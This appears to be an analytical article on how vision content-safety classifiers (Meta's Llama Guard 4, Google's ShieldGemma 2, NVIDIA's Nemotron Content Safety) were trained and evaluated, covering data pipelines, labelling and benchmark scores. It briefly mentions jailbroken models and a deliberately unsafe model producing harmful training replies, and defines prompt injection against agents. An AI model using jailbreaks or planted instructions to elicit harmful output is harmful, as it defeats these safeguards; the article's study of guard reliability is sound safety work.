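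### Reconstructing the older guard's scores

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on a new in-house set, using it to classify only the replies. It published the new guard's scores and their differences from the older guard's. Subtracting each difference from the new score gives the older guard's score, which may be off by a point because Meta rounded both the scores and the differences.

| Test of replies | Recall, new / old | False positive rate, new / old | F1, new / old |
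|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% / 65% | 11% / 14% | 61% / 53% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% / 45% | 3% / 4% | 51% / 51% |
| One image | 41% / 31% | 9% / 9% | 38% / 30% |
| Several images | 61% / 41% | 9% / 10% | 52% / 35% |

"Old" means Llama Guard 3 8B in the two text rows and Llama Guard 3 Vision in the two image rows. For single images, Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 30% (38 − 8). Five months earlier, Meta had reported 93.8% for the same guard on the same task.

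Some of the drop comes from how Meta calculated the scores. On the newer test, it gave the 13 categories equal weight in the average, regardless of how common each category was. But averaging the older test's category scores the same way still gives 87.6%, and no weighting could bring that average below 69.8%, the lowest category score.

The newer test also seems to contain a smaller share of harmful replies, which lowers precision. The single-image scores imply a share of roughly 11%, compared with 30% on the older test. The estimate is rough because Meta published averages, not counts. At that share, a guard that kept its old recall and false positive rate would still have an F1 of about 90%.

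Most of the drop must therefore come from the guard's decisions on individual examples. Its recall fell from 92% to 31%, and its false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 9%. A different threshold can't explain this, because it would have moved both rates in the same direction. Either the guard was much worse at separating harmful from harmless replies in the new material, or the people who labelled that material used a different standard for what counts as harmful.

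Meta does not discuss the difference. One of several possible explanations is that the older test came from the same collection as the training data. In that case, the same people wrote the prompts for both sets, the same Llama models wrote the replies, and the same jailbreaks produced the harmful ones. A guard can learn patterns specific to such a collection and score well on examples held back from it, then fail on examples from elsewhere. Chi and colleagues describe their test set only as internal, so this is a guess.

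Meta may also have deliberately filled the newer test with difficult cases, which could explain why Llama Guard 4 scored only 38% despite its extra training data. A change in labelling standards could also explain the low score. Llama Guard 4 reused the older data, so it presumably learned partly from the older labels, and both guards would then be marked wrong on examples whose labels had changed.

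Whatever the cause, the 93.8% result poorly predicted how the guard would do on a different set of conversations, even one its own developer had assembled. The newer scores are also weak in absolute terms. On single images, Llama Guard 4 missed 59% of the harmful replies and flagged 9% of the harmless ones. Tests by outside researchers, which come later, avoid the problem of a developer choosing both the training set and the test.

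Meta published no prompt classification scores for Llama Guard 4, so there is no newer score to compare with Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 of 0.733. This is unfortunate because the guard depends most on the image when it classifies prompts.

### The comparison on several images

The largest gain in the table is on conversations with several images, where recall rose by 20 points and F1 by 17. The new multi-image examples may not explain this gain, because Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts only one image and Meta gave it just the last one. In the burglary example, it would have received the image of the owners at the airport but not the one of the house.

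The 20 points thus combine the effects of seeing every image and of having trained on such sets. Meta could have separated these effects by giving Llama Guard 4 only the last image too. It could also have joined all the images into one picture for Llama Guard 3 Vision, though this would have reduced their resolution somewhat.

Surprisingly, both guards did better on several images than on one. Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 41% of the harmful replies in the multi-image set with most of the pictures missing, but 31% in the single-image set with none missing. The multi-image conversations were probably easier for some other reason, perhaps because the wording of the replies made the harm obvious. If a reply explains which window of a house to break, a guard can flag it without seeing the house. This explanation agrees with Chi and colleagues' finding that Llama Guard 3 Vision relied mostly on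 the reply.

Most test prompts with images had only a few, most often three. Meta warns that performance may differ on prompts with many more images.

### NVIDIA's description of the labels

NVIDIA also hosts Llama Guard 4, and its *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* contradicts Meta's account of the training data. The overview lists the labelling method as "Human", but Llama Guard 4 reused the data from Llama Guard 3 Vision, part of which Llama 3.1 405B had labelled. NVIDIA's entry could be correct only if people had relabelled those examples, and Meta doesn't mention any relabelling.

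NVIDIA may have misread Meta's reference to "expert human annotators". Those annotators wrote some of the multilingual text, which is different from labelling examples as safe or unsafe. A developer who read only NVIDIA's page would believe that no model had labelled any of the training data. For the test data, NVIDIA lists the collection and labelling methods as "Undisclosed".

### What Meta has disclosed since

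Llama Guard 4 appears to be the newest vision guard Meta has released. In 2026 the company moved from Llama to a new model family called Muse, and it has published less about the classifiers that protect Muse.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, covers the first model in the Muse family, which takes images as well as text. Meta tested its assistant separately for each type of input and output, using language models calibrated against human annotation as judges. It kept the test sets out of the model's training data. Meta lists "inference-time classifiers", which run while the assistant is in use, as one layer of protection, alongside safety training and product-level guardrails. In its account of content safety, Meta does not describe the classifiers' training data or state whether they examine images.

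Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, describes a similar layer in the personal agent that Meta launched in September. A separate service runs models and classifiers that check the main model's inputs and outputs for the most severe risks and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The agent runs in an isolated part of the system, away from this service.

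Anyone who downloads a model has to supply their own classifiers, since companies that run their own assistants can keep theirs private. Meta first released the weights of a Muse model in October 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), mentions extra safety training for the model but no accompanying guard. Developers who want a vision guard from Meta apparently still have to use Llama Guard 4, which Meta designed for the Llama 4 models.

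## ShieldGemma 2: a pipeline for generated images

ShieldGemma 2 classifies one image at a time against one written policy. Meta tells developers not to use its own guards for image classification. Google built ShieldGemma 2 from Gemma 3 4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters.

Google has published much more about its training images than Meta has. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups of images: about 30,000 that Google generated according to a plan, 120,000 from the web, and an unspecified number of generated borderline pictures. A model from Google's Gemini family labeled the training images.

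### From a policy to a picture

The pipeline starts with a problem definition that covers the policy, its exceptions, the input and output formats, and a few worked examples. Google wrote one for each of three policies.

| Policy | What an image must not contain |
|---|---|
| Sexual | Explicit or graphic sexual acts |
| Danger | Content that facilitates or encourages harmful activities, such as building explosives |
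| Violence | Shocking, sensational or gratuitous violence, such as extreme injury |

For each policy, a generator then builds several taxonomies, which are trees that divide a subject into finer parts. One tree divides broad topics into subtopics. Other trees cover the context, region, demographic group and style of the image.

The generator writes prompts by combining leaves, the end points of the trees. In an example from Zeng and colleagues for the danger policy, the leaves are terrorism (with the subtopic of arms and ammunition), social media, Africa and pointillism. The resulting prompt describes a pointillist painting of a man firing a rifle into a busy market in Marrakech. The generator added the city and the market, and nothing in the prompt refers to social media.

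As with DALL·E 3, the prompt would be a poor source for a label. An image violates the danger policy only if it facilitates or encourages harm, which a painting of a shooting may not do. The painting might violate the violence policy instead, depending on how much blood appears in the generated image.

Google used its image generator, Imagen, to make around 10,000 images per policy in various shapes and resolutions. After each round, Google assessed the results and adjusted the model settings, the taxonomies and the worked examples. Zeng and colleagues do not mention whether Imagen's safeguards were on. If they were, Imagen may have refused or softened the most severe prompts, leaving fewer severe images in the set.

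The pipeline seems to produce harmless pictures as well as harmful ones, even though every topic in a tree relates to the policy's kind of harm. In Google's test set, which comes from the same kind of pipeline, 39% of the pictures for the sexual policy break it, as do 32% of those for violence and 67% of those for danger. If the training pictures are similar, they include thousands of harmless pictures on topics close to the harm.

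### How the trees grow

For this pipeline, Zeng and colleagues cite the workshop paper *Orchestrating Synthetic Data with Reasoning* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2025). *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Simula, more fully. *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world* (Davidson and Harkous, 2026) names ShieldGemma among the models that Simula helped Google build.

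Simula works in these steps:

1. A model reads a description of the desired dataset and proposes the factors that should vary, such as topic or style. A person or a model accepts or rejects each factor.
2. The model grows a tree for each factor, one level at a time. For each node it receives the node's ancestors and siblings, and it proposes child nodes several times over, because a single attempt can miss rare cases.
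3. In a separate call, the model acts as a critic of the pooled proposals. It adds, removes, merges and edits nodes. It can also write a plan for the next level, so that all branches become equally detailed.
4. The model decides which trees to combine and how often. This prevents absurd combinations, such as a horror novel for toddlers.
5. From each combination of nodes, the model writes several scenarios together and the system picks one at random. Separate calls would tend to produce near-copies.
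6. The model makes a chosen fraction of the scenarios more complex, for instance by adding constraints or unusual cases.
7. The model produces the item itself, and a critic checks it against the scenario. If the item fails, the model revises it or the system drops it.

For items with a right answer, Simula uses two critics. One checks whether the answer is correct, and the other independently checks whether it is incorrect. Relying on only one of these checks could skew the result, because language models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

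Zeng and colleagues describe the trees and the combined prompts but do not mention the added complexity or the critics, so ShieldGemma 2 may have used only part of the method.

The trees' coverage matters because Google will not deliberately generate images for a missing branch. Davidson and colleagues compared Simula's trees with trees made by experts. For harmful online content, Simula's tree matched 75% of the experts' concepts, while a tree from a single request to the model matched 59%. Simula's tree also included relevant concepts that the experts had left out, equal in number to 87% of the experts' own. Models from the same family generated the trees and judged the matches, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

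In a test on English high-school questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, the critics rejected 46 of 624 answers. Of the accepted answers, 94% were correct, compared with 52% of the rejected ones. Rejection raised accuracy from about 91% to 94% but also discarded roughly 24 correct answers.

All the experiments with Simula used text. Davidson and colleagues see no reason it would not work for other kinds of data, but images add a difficulty because one model writes the scenario and another, Imagen, generates the picture. Imagen can leave out the detail that made the scenario interesting, and a critic would have to check the picture to detect the omission.

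### What 10,000 pictures can cover

Google has not published the size of its trees. If there were five, one each for topic, context, region, demographic group and style, with 20 leaves each, they would allow 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations. 10,000 pictures would cover at most about 0.3% of them.

Few harms depend on all five factors at once, so this is less serious than it sounds. The next table shows how well 10,000 random combinations cover any one, two or more of the factors.

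| Factors considered together | Combinations | Average pictures per combination | Share with at least one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 500 | All |
| Two | 400 | 25 | Practically all |
| Three | 8,000 | 1.25 | About 71% |
| Four | 160,000 | 0.06 | About 6% |
| Five | 3,200,000 | 0.003 | About 0.3% |

Whether a picture of a wound breaks the violence policy may depend on the topic and context, because the picture could illustrate a first-aid lesson or accompany a boast about a beating. The guard would get about 25 pictures for each pair of topic and context. Visual style, such as pixel art or watercolour, rarely affects whether the picture breaks the policy, so the gaps in the lower rows matter little.

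Independent sampling also makes every region appear equally often with every topic, so the images don't teach the guard to associate a particular region or group with violence. Web images aren't balanced this way. However, Simula's fourth step lets the model give some combinations more weight, and careless weights could bring the association back. For example, if the model mostly paired a tree of terrorism topics with African and Middle Eastern settings, the images would teach the guard to associate those regions with terrorism.

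Davidson and colleagues found that real datasets almost always covered less of a taxonomy than Simula's data did. The comparison favours Simula, since Simula also produced the taxonomies. They acknowledge that concluding real data miss large areas requires assuming that the taxonomies are comprehensive.

### Web images chosen by their captions

The 120,000 web images come from WebLI, a Google collection of about 10 billion captioned images. WebLI dates from 2022, before generated images were common online, so nearly all of its images are probably real.

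Google took a large random sample from WebLI and ran a text safety classifier on the captions. It kept an image if the classifier gave its caption a probability above 0.1 of violating at least one category. It then picked 120,000 of these images at random.

The classifier never received the images, so the result depends on what people write under their pictures. Four invented cases illustrate this:

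| Image | Caption | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A gunman in a street | "Gunman opens fire downtown" | Kept |
| A steel cabinet | "Gun safe for sale, hardly used" | Kept |
| A body beside a wrecked car | "Route 9, Tuesday morning" | Left out |
| Raspberry jam across white tiles | "Breakfast went well" | Left out |

The car crash is the obvious example of an image this method misses. The method misses some of the worst images online because their captions are empty or deliberately vague. It also misses images that are harmful because of the words in them, unless the caption repeats those words.

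The jam picture is also excluded, because nothing in its caption would raise the classifier's score. It would have been a good borderline example, since it looks like gore but is harmless. The harmless web images that pass the filter resemble the gun safe, with a caption that suggests harm and a picture that shows none. They probably make up much of the set, because a threshold of 0.1 is low. Ordinary pictures with ordinary captions are rare in the set, although they are most of what a guard classifies on a live service.

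Unlike OpenAI, which at first took the labels for DALL·E 3's filter from prompts, Google used captions only to choose images and labelled the images afterwards. A misleading caption therefore leaves Google with one fewer example but does not cause an image to be mislabelled.

Captions can't correct an imbalance among web images either. Google drew its 120,000 images at random from those that passed, so a common theme, such as film posters with guns, would fill far more of the set than a rare one. The generated images partly make up for this, because Google can generate as many images of a rare subject as it wants.

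The mixture could also teach the guard to treat a generated look as a sign of harm, for example if 50% of the generated images broke a policy but only 10% of the web images did. Google has not published the actual percentages for either group.

### The removal of abuse material

Google states in the model card that it filtered the training data for child sexual abuse material, but it doesn't describe the method or say how many images it removed. Companies can filter by comparing files with a list of known abuse images, which misses new ones, or by using a classifier, which misses some abuse images and flags some harmless ones.

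The sexual content policy covers explicit acts but doesn't mention age. The guard may well flag many images of child sexual abuse because they resemble adult pornography, but Google reports no test of this. An illegal image that shows no explicit act could pass, so an operator needs a separate tool for child sexual abuse material.

### Borderline pictures found through words

For the borderline set, Google generated image prompts that ShieldGemma 1, its older text classifier, misclassified, according to ratings from a much larger Gemini model. The errors included both false alarms and misses. Google then generated images from these prompts.

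These examples were therefore difficult to classify as text, but the images generated from them are not always difficult. For example, the invented prompt "He finally gave her what she deserved" is hard to classify because it could describe a prize or a punch. Once Imagen has drawn one or the other, the picture may be easy to classify. The reverse is true of the jam on white tiles, which is hard to classify as an image but easy as a sentence. Both text models would call the sentence safe, so the method would never select it.

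Some prompts should stay difficult to classify. "An actor dies on stage in a pool of ketchup" could mislead a text classifier, and a picture of the scene could mislead an image classifier for much the same reason. Google could have searched for difficult pictures directly by running an early version of ShieldGemma 2 on generated images and keeping those that it and Gemini classified differently, but Zeng and colleagues do not describe such a step.

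The choice of ShieldGemma 1 also affects which prompts count as difficult. *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports that its developers aimed the data at four harms: hate, danger, sexual content and harassment. They also trained the model on violence, but only 70 of the 4,500 examples in their test set had that label. Some of the model's mistakes on violent prompts may reflect a shortage of training examples, so the prompts it misclassifies are not necessarily borderline.

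### Labels from Gemini

Gemini 2 Flash, a fast general-purpose model, labelled the training images. Google gave it the policy and a few worked examples rather than training it for the task. Google also had it split each decision into smaller questions along a decision tree, a technique called Tree-of-Thoughts.

Google has not published its decision trees, but one for the violence policy might contain three questions. Applied to a photograph of surgery, the first would be whether the image shows an injury or exposed organs, which it does. The second would be whether the injury is extreme, which it arguably is. The third would be whether the depiction is shocking, sensational or gratuitous. It is not, because it shows surgeons at work, so the image is labeled "safe". A model that had to answer in one step might have labeled the image a violation because of the blood.

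This approach spares Google most of the cost of human annotation and makes the policy easy to change. If Google decided to permit surgery only in educational material, it could edit the instructions and relabel every image. For ShieldGemma 1, three people rated each example and the majority decided the label. That process produced 15,000 labelled texts for training and testing, while Gemini labelled ten times as many web and planned images for ShieldGemma 2.

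ShieldGemma 2 also learns Gemini's mistakes, because it is trained on Gemini's labels. Zeng and colleagues do not compare these labels with human ones. Google's model card mentions, in a passage on evaluation, that people also labelled images and looked for cases the model had missed, but it does not say how many images they checked or how often they disagreed with Gemini.

Simula's text experiments give some idea of how much the labelling model matters. The student was Gemma 3 4B, which is also the base model for ShieldGemma 2, and the teacher was a newer Gemini model. On one cybersecurity task, where the teacher scored 70%, the student rose from 40% to 65%, and more data did not raise its score further.

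The effect of difficult examples also depended on the teacher. On school mathematics, where the teacher was right 88% of the time, training on complex problems gave 10% higher accuracy than training on simple ones. On law exams, where the teacher was right 57% of the time, more data helped only if the examples were simple. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the teacher got too many of the complex ones wrong. The same problem could affect Google's borderline images, since those are the ones Gemini is most likely to mislabel.

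### Bare answers and explanations

Google randomly split the training data in half. On one half, ShieldGemma 2 learned to answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the image violates the policy. On the other half, it learned to include a short explanation with its answer, which a separate language model had condensed from Gemini's longer reasoning.

The explanations are meant to improve the guard's reasoning about safety. For the operation photograph, "No, because this is medical treatment" identifies the feature that mattered, which a bare "No" does not. Zeng and colleagues do not report a version trained only on bare answers, so it is unknown whether the explanations helped. In use, the guard's score comes from the first word of its answer, so an operator does not see an explanation.

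Training ran for 4,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 256,000 examples in total. That is enough to use each of the 150,000 web and planned images about 1.7 times, ignoring the borderline set. If Google paired every image with all three policies, there were at least 450,000 questions, and training didn't include many of them.

Operators can replace Google's policies with their own, but the guard was trained on only three policies. Meta varied the list of categories from one training example to the next, so that its guards had to use the list. Zeng and colleagues describe nothing similar, and they note that they did not tune the guard for any other policies. A guard trained on only three texts can learn to recognise which one it has been given without using the details. An operator who adds "medical images are allowed" to the violence policy should check that the addition changes the results.

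### From an answer to a score

ShieldGemma 2 turns its answer into a number between 0 and 1 with this formula:

score = (exp(LL(Yes) / T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes) / T) + exp(LL(No) / T) + 2α)

LL(Yes) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its next word, and LL(No) is the same for "No". With the settings T = 1 and α = 0, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

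| Probability of "Yes" / "No" | T = 1, α = 0 | T = 2, α = 0 | T = 1, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Raising T moves every score towards 0.5 but keeps the images in the same order, so an operator could get the same decisions by changing the threshold instead. Raising α can change the order. In the second row, the model assigns 92% of the probability to words other than "Yes" and "No", which is a sign that something has gone wrong, and α moves that score much closer to 0.5.

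Google set α to 0 and T to 1 for the published results of *ShieldGemma*. Zeng and colleagues do not give the values for ShieldGemma 2.

### Results on Google's own test

Google's internal test has about 500 generated pictures for each policy. Zeng and colleagues compared ShieldGemma 2 with Gemma 3 4B without guard training, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and LlavaGuard 7B, an open-source image guard. They gave all four models Google's policies. The last row is calculated from the share of harmful pictures in the test.

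| F1 (%) | Sexual | Danger | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 88.6 | 93.7 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3 | 91.0 | 57.3 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 80.0 | 85.8 | 57.0 |
| Flagging every picture | 56.1 | 80.2 | 48.5 |

The danger score looks the best, but danger is also the category where a guard that flagged every image would score highest. Two thirds of the danger images are harmful, so such a guard would reach an F1 of 80.2%. LlavaGuard seems to have flagged everything when Zeng and colleagues ran it with its original policies, since its recall was 100% and its precision 67.0%. Google's model card gives LlavaGuard a recall of 47.2% on danger, and the difference is unexplained.

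The comparison with Gemma 3 is the most informative about the training data, because Gemma 3 is the same model before the safety training and was given the same instructions. The training added 6.1 points on sexual content, 9.5 on danger and 4.9 on violence. Zeng and colleagues chose the best threshold for both models, which probably raises both models' scores a little. Without a chosen threshold, ShieldGemma 2's F1 falls by only 0.8%.

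GPT-4o mini flagged every violent picture, but its precision of 40.2% implies that it also flagged about 70% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma 2 flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the models apply words such as "gratuitous", which ShieldGemma 2 learned from thousands of examples.

Zeng and colleagues also report an average of 89.1% for "PR-AUC", a measure that covers all possible thresholds. The figure is probably mislabeled, because it is identical to the average of the three F1 scores, and the reported leads over the other models match the differences in average F1.

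The bigger problem is that Google made the test with the same kind of pipeline as the generated training pictures, including the taxonomies and the combined prompts. A guard can therefore do well by learning how Google's generator usually depicts terrorism, for instance. Every test picture is generated, so the test also doesn't measure how well a guard handles photographs, although 80% of the training images outside the borderline set came from the web.

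### What the borderline pictures added

Zeng and colleagues trained a second version of the guard without the borderline pictures. The numbers of false alarms below are calculated by assuming exactly 500 test pictures per policy.

| Policy | F1 without | F1 with | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 88.6 | 88.6 | 29 of 305 | 25 of 305 |
| Danger | 91.3 | 93.7 | 27 of 165 | 14 of 165 |
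| Violence | 82.3 | 85.0 | 45 of 340 | 35 of 340 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Recall rose by only one point on danger and 0.8 on violence, or about four more harmful pictures caught in total. On sexual content, false alarms fell but misses rose slightly, and F1 did not change. Training on the borderline pictures seems to have mainly reduced how often the guard flags frightening but acceptable pictures.

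The gains amount to about a dozen decisions per policy, and Zeng and colleagues give no margin of error. The version trained without borderline pictures also had fewer generated pictures to learn from, so the gains may come partly from quantity rather than difficulty. Replacing the borderline pictures with an equal number of ordinary generated ones would have separated the two effects. Zeng and colleagues don't give the size of the borderline set, so readers can't judge how large the effect of quantity might be.

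### A test on 603 outside images

Zeng and colleagues also tested the guard on 603 real and generated images from UnsafeBench, a public collection by another research group. They kept only the categories closest to Google's policies and relabelled the images under those policies, which changed many labels from unsafe to safe.

Zeng and colleagues did not report F1 for images of danger and violence because so few of those images still counted as harmful. They instead reported the share of harmless images that each guard correctly passed.

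| Policy | Measure (%) | ShieldGemma 2 | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 3 4B | LlavaGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | F1 | 64.2 | 57.1 | 50.4 | 42.1 |
| Danger | Harmless images passed | 88.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 68.6 |
| Violence | Harmless images passed | 95.9 | 62.5 | 57.3 | 40.1 |

On sexual content, ShieldGemma 2's F1 was 24 points lower than on the internal test. The guard may have been worse at judging unfamiliar images, but F1 also falls when harmful images are rarer. With the internal test's recall of 89.7% and false positive rate of about 8%, the guard would have an F1 of 64% on a set in which 8% of the images were harmful. Zeng and colleagues do not give the actual share. A share close to 8% would explain the whole drop, while a much higher one would mean that the guard did worse on these images.

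In the violence test, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of the harmless images, while GPT-4o mini flagged 37.5%. This doesn't show how well ShieldGemma 2 detects violence, because a guard that never flagged anything would make no such errors, and Zeng and colleagues do not report how many of the violent images it caught.

For danger, they do report recall, which is 100% for ShieldGemma 2 and 80% for both GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3. A recall of 80% could come from as few as five harmful images, in which case GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 each missed only one.

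Although the images came from elsewhere, the new labels make the test less independent. ShieldGemma 2 had learned Google's interpretation of the policies from Gemini's labels, and Google's researchers decided which answers counted as correct in the test. The results are good evidence that the guard can apply Google's interpretation of the violence policy to harmless images from other sources, but weaker evidence that another organisation would agree with its decisions.

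Zeng and colleagues also combine the real and generated images in their results. Google has therefore published no score for ShieldGemma 2 on real images alone, and it is unclear whether the 120,000 web images made the guard as reliable on photographs as on Imagen's output.

### No successor so far

ShieldGemma 2 appears to be Google's newest open image guard. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page lists only two versions, the text classifiers from 2024 and the image classifier from 2025. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announcement came out in April, but Google does not seem to have released a ShieldGemma built on Gemma 4.

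Google has continued to use the data pipeline internally. Davidson and Harkous report that Simula supplies most of the synthetic data for the safety classifiers that protect Gemini on phones and on Google's servers. They do not say whether those data include images.

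## Nemotron Content Safety: mostly real photographs labelled by people

NVIDIA released two vision guards in 2026, Nemotron 3 Content Safety in March and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety in June. Both have four billion parameters and, like ShieldGemma 2, started from Google's Gemma 3 4B. NVIDIA relied mainly on real images and human labels, whereas for ShieldGemma 2 Google generated pictures according to a plan and had a Gemini model label the training images.

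The guards take a user's request and, optionally, an image and a reply. They label the user's input and any reply separately, and list the violated categories on request. Nemotron 3.5 also accepts a policy written by the operator and can give its reasoning before it answers.

### Where the images came from

The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) lists three sources of real images: internal NVIDIA data, Wikimedia, and harmless images from Nemotron VLM Dataset v2, an existing NVIDIA dataset. The harmless images include scanned documents, charts and diagrams. The card for *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* lists only that dataset and images from NVIDIA's ThreatOps team, so Wikimedia seems to be new in 3.5.

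Nemotron 3 had about 86,000 training examples, some of them text only. Each example has at most one image, so there were at most about 86,000 images, a tighter limit than the "less than a million" NVIDIA gives. The number of different images may be far lower. People wrote the prompts in English and NVIDIA translated them with Google Translate, so the same photograph could appear with prompts in up to 12 languages.

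*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of the images in the human-annotated part of the data are "real photographs or text on a plain background". The share of photographs among all the training images could be lower, because this figure excludes the synthetic part of the data and counts pictures of plain text, which a short program can produce. A set with 59% photographs and 40% text pictures would fit the description. Singh and colleagues do not publish the actual split.

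### Matching photographs to prompts

Singh and colleagues describe three ways of working, which differ in what the annotators received.

| What annotators received | What they did |
|---|---|
| A prompt and an image caption, both from a synthetic data pipeline | Searched approved sources for a matching image, and skipped the example or used another image if they found none |
| A real image | Discarded it if it suited no safety category, and otherwise wrote a prompt for it |
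| A list of approved sources | Chose a category, found an image and wrote a prompt |

In each case, three vision-language models then supplied a candidate reply, and the annotator labelled the prompt, image and reply.

The first method resembles Google's pipeline for ShieldGemma 2 except in the last step. Google used Imagen to generate the planned scene, while NVIDIA's annotators had to find a photograph of it. Singh and colleagues had expected this method to be the most efficient, but annotators worked 25–30% more slowly than when they received an image and wrote the prompt themselves, because they had trouble finding matches and often settled for a different picture. Wikimedia may have no photograph of a handwritten threat taped to a shop door, for example, though an image generator can draw one in seconds.

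Starting from the image avoids the search. But the collection then determines which harms the guard learns about, and it contains no examples of harms that nobody photographed.

One person labelled each example. Examples that failed a quality check went back to the same annotator for correction, and NVIDIA also audited a random 10% of the annotations. For ShieldGemma 1, Google instead took the majority view of three people. Relying on a single annotator is a particular weakness when that person also wrote the prompt. Someone who types "how do I buy this" under a photograph of a market stall knows which object they meant, and may confidently label a prompt that a stranger would find ambiguous. Singh and colleagues report neither an agreement rate nor the number of errors the audit found.

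### Setting aside very graphic images

NVIDIA told its annotators to ignore samples with very graphic images. They could mark an image as unusable and tick a box giving the reason. Annotators still saw the image, but did not have to write a prompt about it or judge a reply to it.

The rule removes some of the clearest violations from the training data. This may have little effect on the guard, because one that has learned to flag a bleeding wound will probably flag a worse one.

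Losing the harmless graphic images may matter more. Photographs from surgery, war reporting and forensic teaching can be very graphic, and many policies allow them. They are useful borderline examples, but annotators who followed the rule would have set them aside too. A hospital or news agency should therefore test the guard on its own pictures before using it.

NVIDIA has not published the number of images that annotators set aside, although it should be able to count them from the tick boxes. It also reports no separate score for very graphic images. Synthetic data could have filled the gap, and Singh and colleagues mention material that is unsafe for annotators to produce as one reason for using it, but they used it mainly for refusals and jailbreaks.

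### What the synthetic data was for

Only about 10% of Nemotron 3's training data was synthetic, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B* (2026), a post announcing the guard. That is roughly 8,600 of the 86,000 examples. The figure presumably counts only the examples that NVIDIA generated to fill gaps. It can't include everything a model produced, because models also wrote replies for the human-annotated examples and Google Translate produced the prompts in other languages.

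NVIDIA lists several uses for them:

- It got more varied replies by using several models and by asking a model to adopt a persona.
- It reworded replies to suit different cultures, and human prompts to change their tone or English dialect.
- It generated different kinds of refusals.
- It created jailbreak prompts or images.
- It produced harmless requests and images followed by unsafe replies.

The last kind was rare in the human-annotated data, probably because assistants seldom give a harmful answer to a harmless question. Without such examples, a response classifier can learn to judge the reply by the request. NVIDIA trained a small Nemotron model to produce unsafe replies, whereas Meta jailbroke its Llama models. NVIDIA's replies should therefore contain no traces of a jailbreak. But replies from one small model may share a style, which the guard could learn to recognise.

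NVIDIA names these models for Nemotron 3.5:

| Job | Models |
|---|---|
| Writing prompts and replies | The internal Nemotron 4B model trained to give unsafe replies, Qwen 235B, Gemma 3 27B, Mixtral 8x22B |
| Labelling some of the synthetic examples | Qwen 235B, Gemma 3 27B, Pixtral 12B |
| Writing explanations and shortening them | Qwen3.5 397B, Qwen3-Next 80B |

NVIDIA's records for Nemotron 3 are less consistent. The *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* page in its API documentation lists Qwen 235B as both a writer and a judge, but the card on its model-hosting site omits it. The announcement also lists Microsoft's Phi-4 as part of the synthetic data pipeline.

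NVIDIA uses Qwen and Gemma as both writers and judges. If Gemma doesn't recognise a reply as harmful when writing it, it may also miss the harm when judging it. The guard also comes from the Gemma family and could miss the same harm. NVIDIA does not compare the judges' labels with human ones or report what share of the synthetic examples the judges labelled.

### NVIDIA's case for real images

Singh and colleagues argue that earlier safety datasets rely heavily on synthetic images, which are often blurry or low in resolution and lack the "cultural texture" of what people upload. They cite as examples VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, two public datasets they also use as tests.

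The criticism does not fit VLGuard well. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) took VLGuard's images from existing datasets of private photographs, hateful and political memes, harmful objects and bad advertisements. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the instructions and answers, so the synthetic part that the paper describes is the text. The criticism fits MM-SafetyBench better. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used images generated with Stable Diffusion XL, as well as pictures of words. Still, the generated images were 1024 × 1024 pixels, more than the 896 × 896 that NVIDIA's guards take as input.

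NVIDIA's broader argument is more convincing. The company points out in its announcement that AI agents work with screenshots, PDFs, memes and phone photographs. A guard for such agents should learn from the same kinds of images, which often have bad lighting, odd crops and irrelevant objects that an image generator might leave out.

Real images can also be unrepresentative. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their images came from a few approved sources, which may overrepresent some regions, groups and styles.

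The photographs also raise privacy problems. In its privacy statement for Nemotron 3, NVIDIA confirms that it used personal data, lists consent as "Unknown", and reports no mechanism for people to see or delete their data.

Conversely, a guard trained on photographs may do worse on generated pictures. NVIDIA warns on the *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* catalogue page that the model "may struggle to classify synthetically generated images". It gives no figures, but the warning resembles Meta's for its Llama Guard models. The risk matters more each year as image generators produce a growing share of uploads.

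### What NVIDIA released

Singh and colleagues required the project to release both the model and its training data openly, under permissive licences. The human-annotated image examples are the largest part of the dataset they describe, followed in roughly descending order of size by multilingual text conversations, the harmless documents and charts, examples of following an operator's rules, and the synthetic examples. Meta and Google have released no comparable training data for their vision guards, so outside researchers can inspect much more here.

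Licensing and privacy restrictions prevented NVIDIA from publishing some of the training and evaluation data, and Singh and colleagues do not specify which parts or how much. Such restrictions are more likely to affect photographs than text from a language model. If many of the missing items are photographs, nobody outside NVIDIA can check the 99% figure by counting.

NVIDIA licenses Nemotron 3.5 under the OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.1, together with Google's terms and prohibited-use policy for Gemma. Singh and colleagues do not name a licence for the dataset, but they mention that the images came with varying restrictions, so a developer who wants to reuse them should check the terms for each source.

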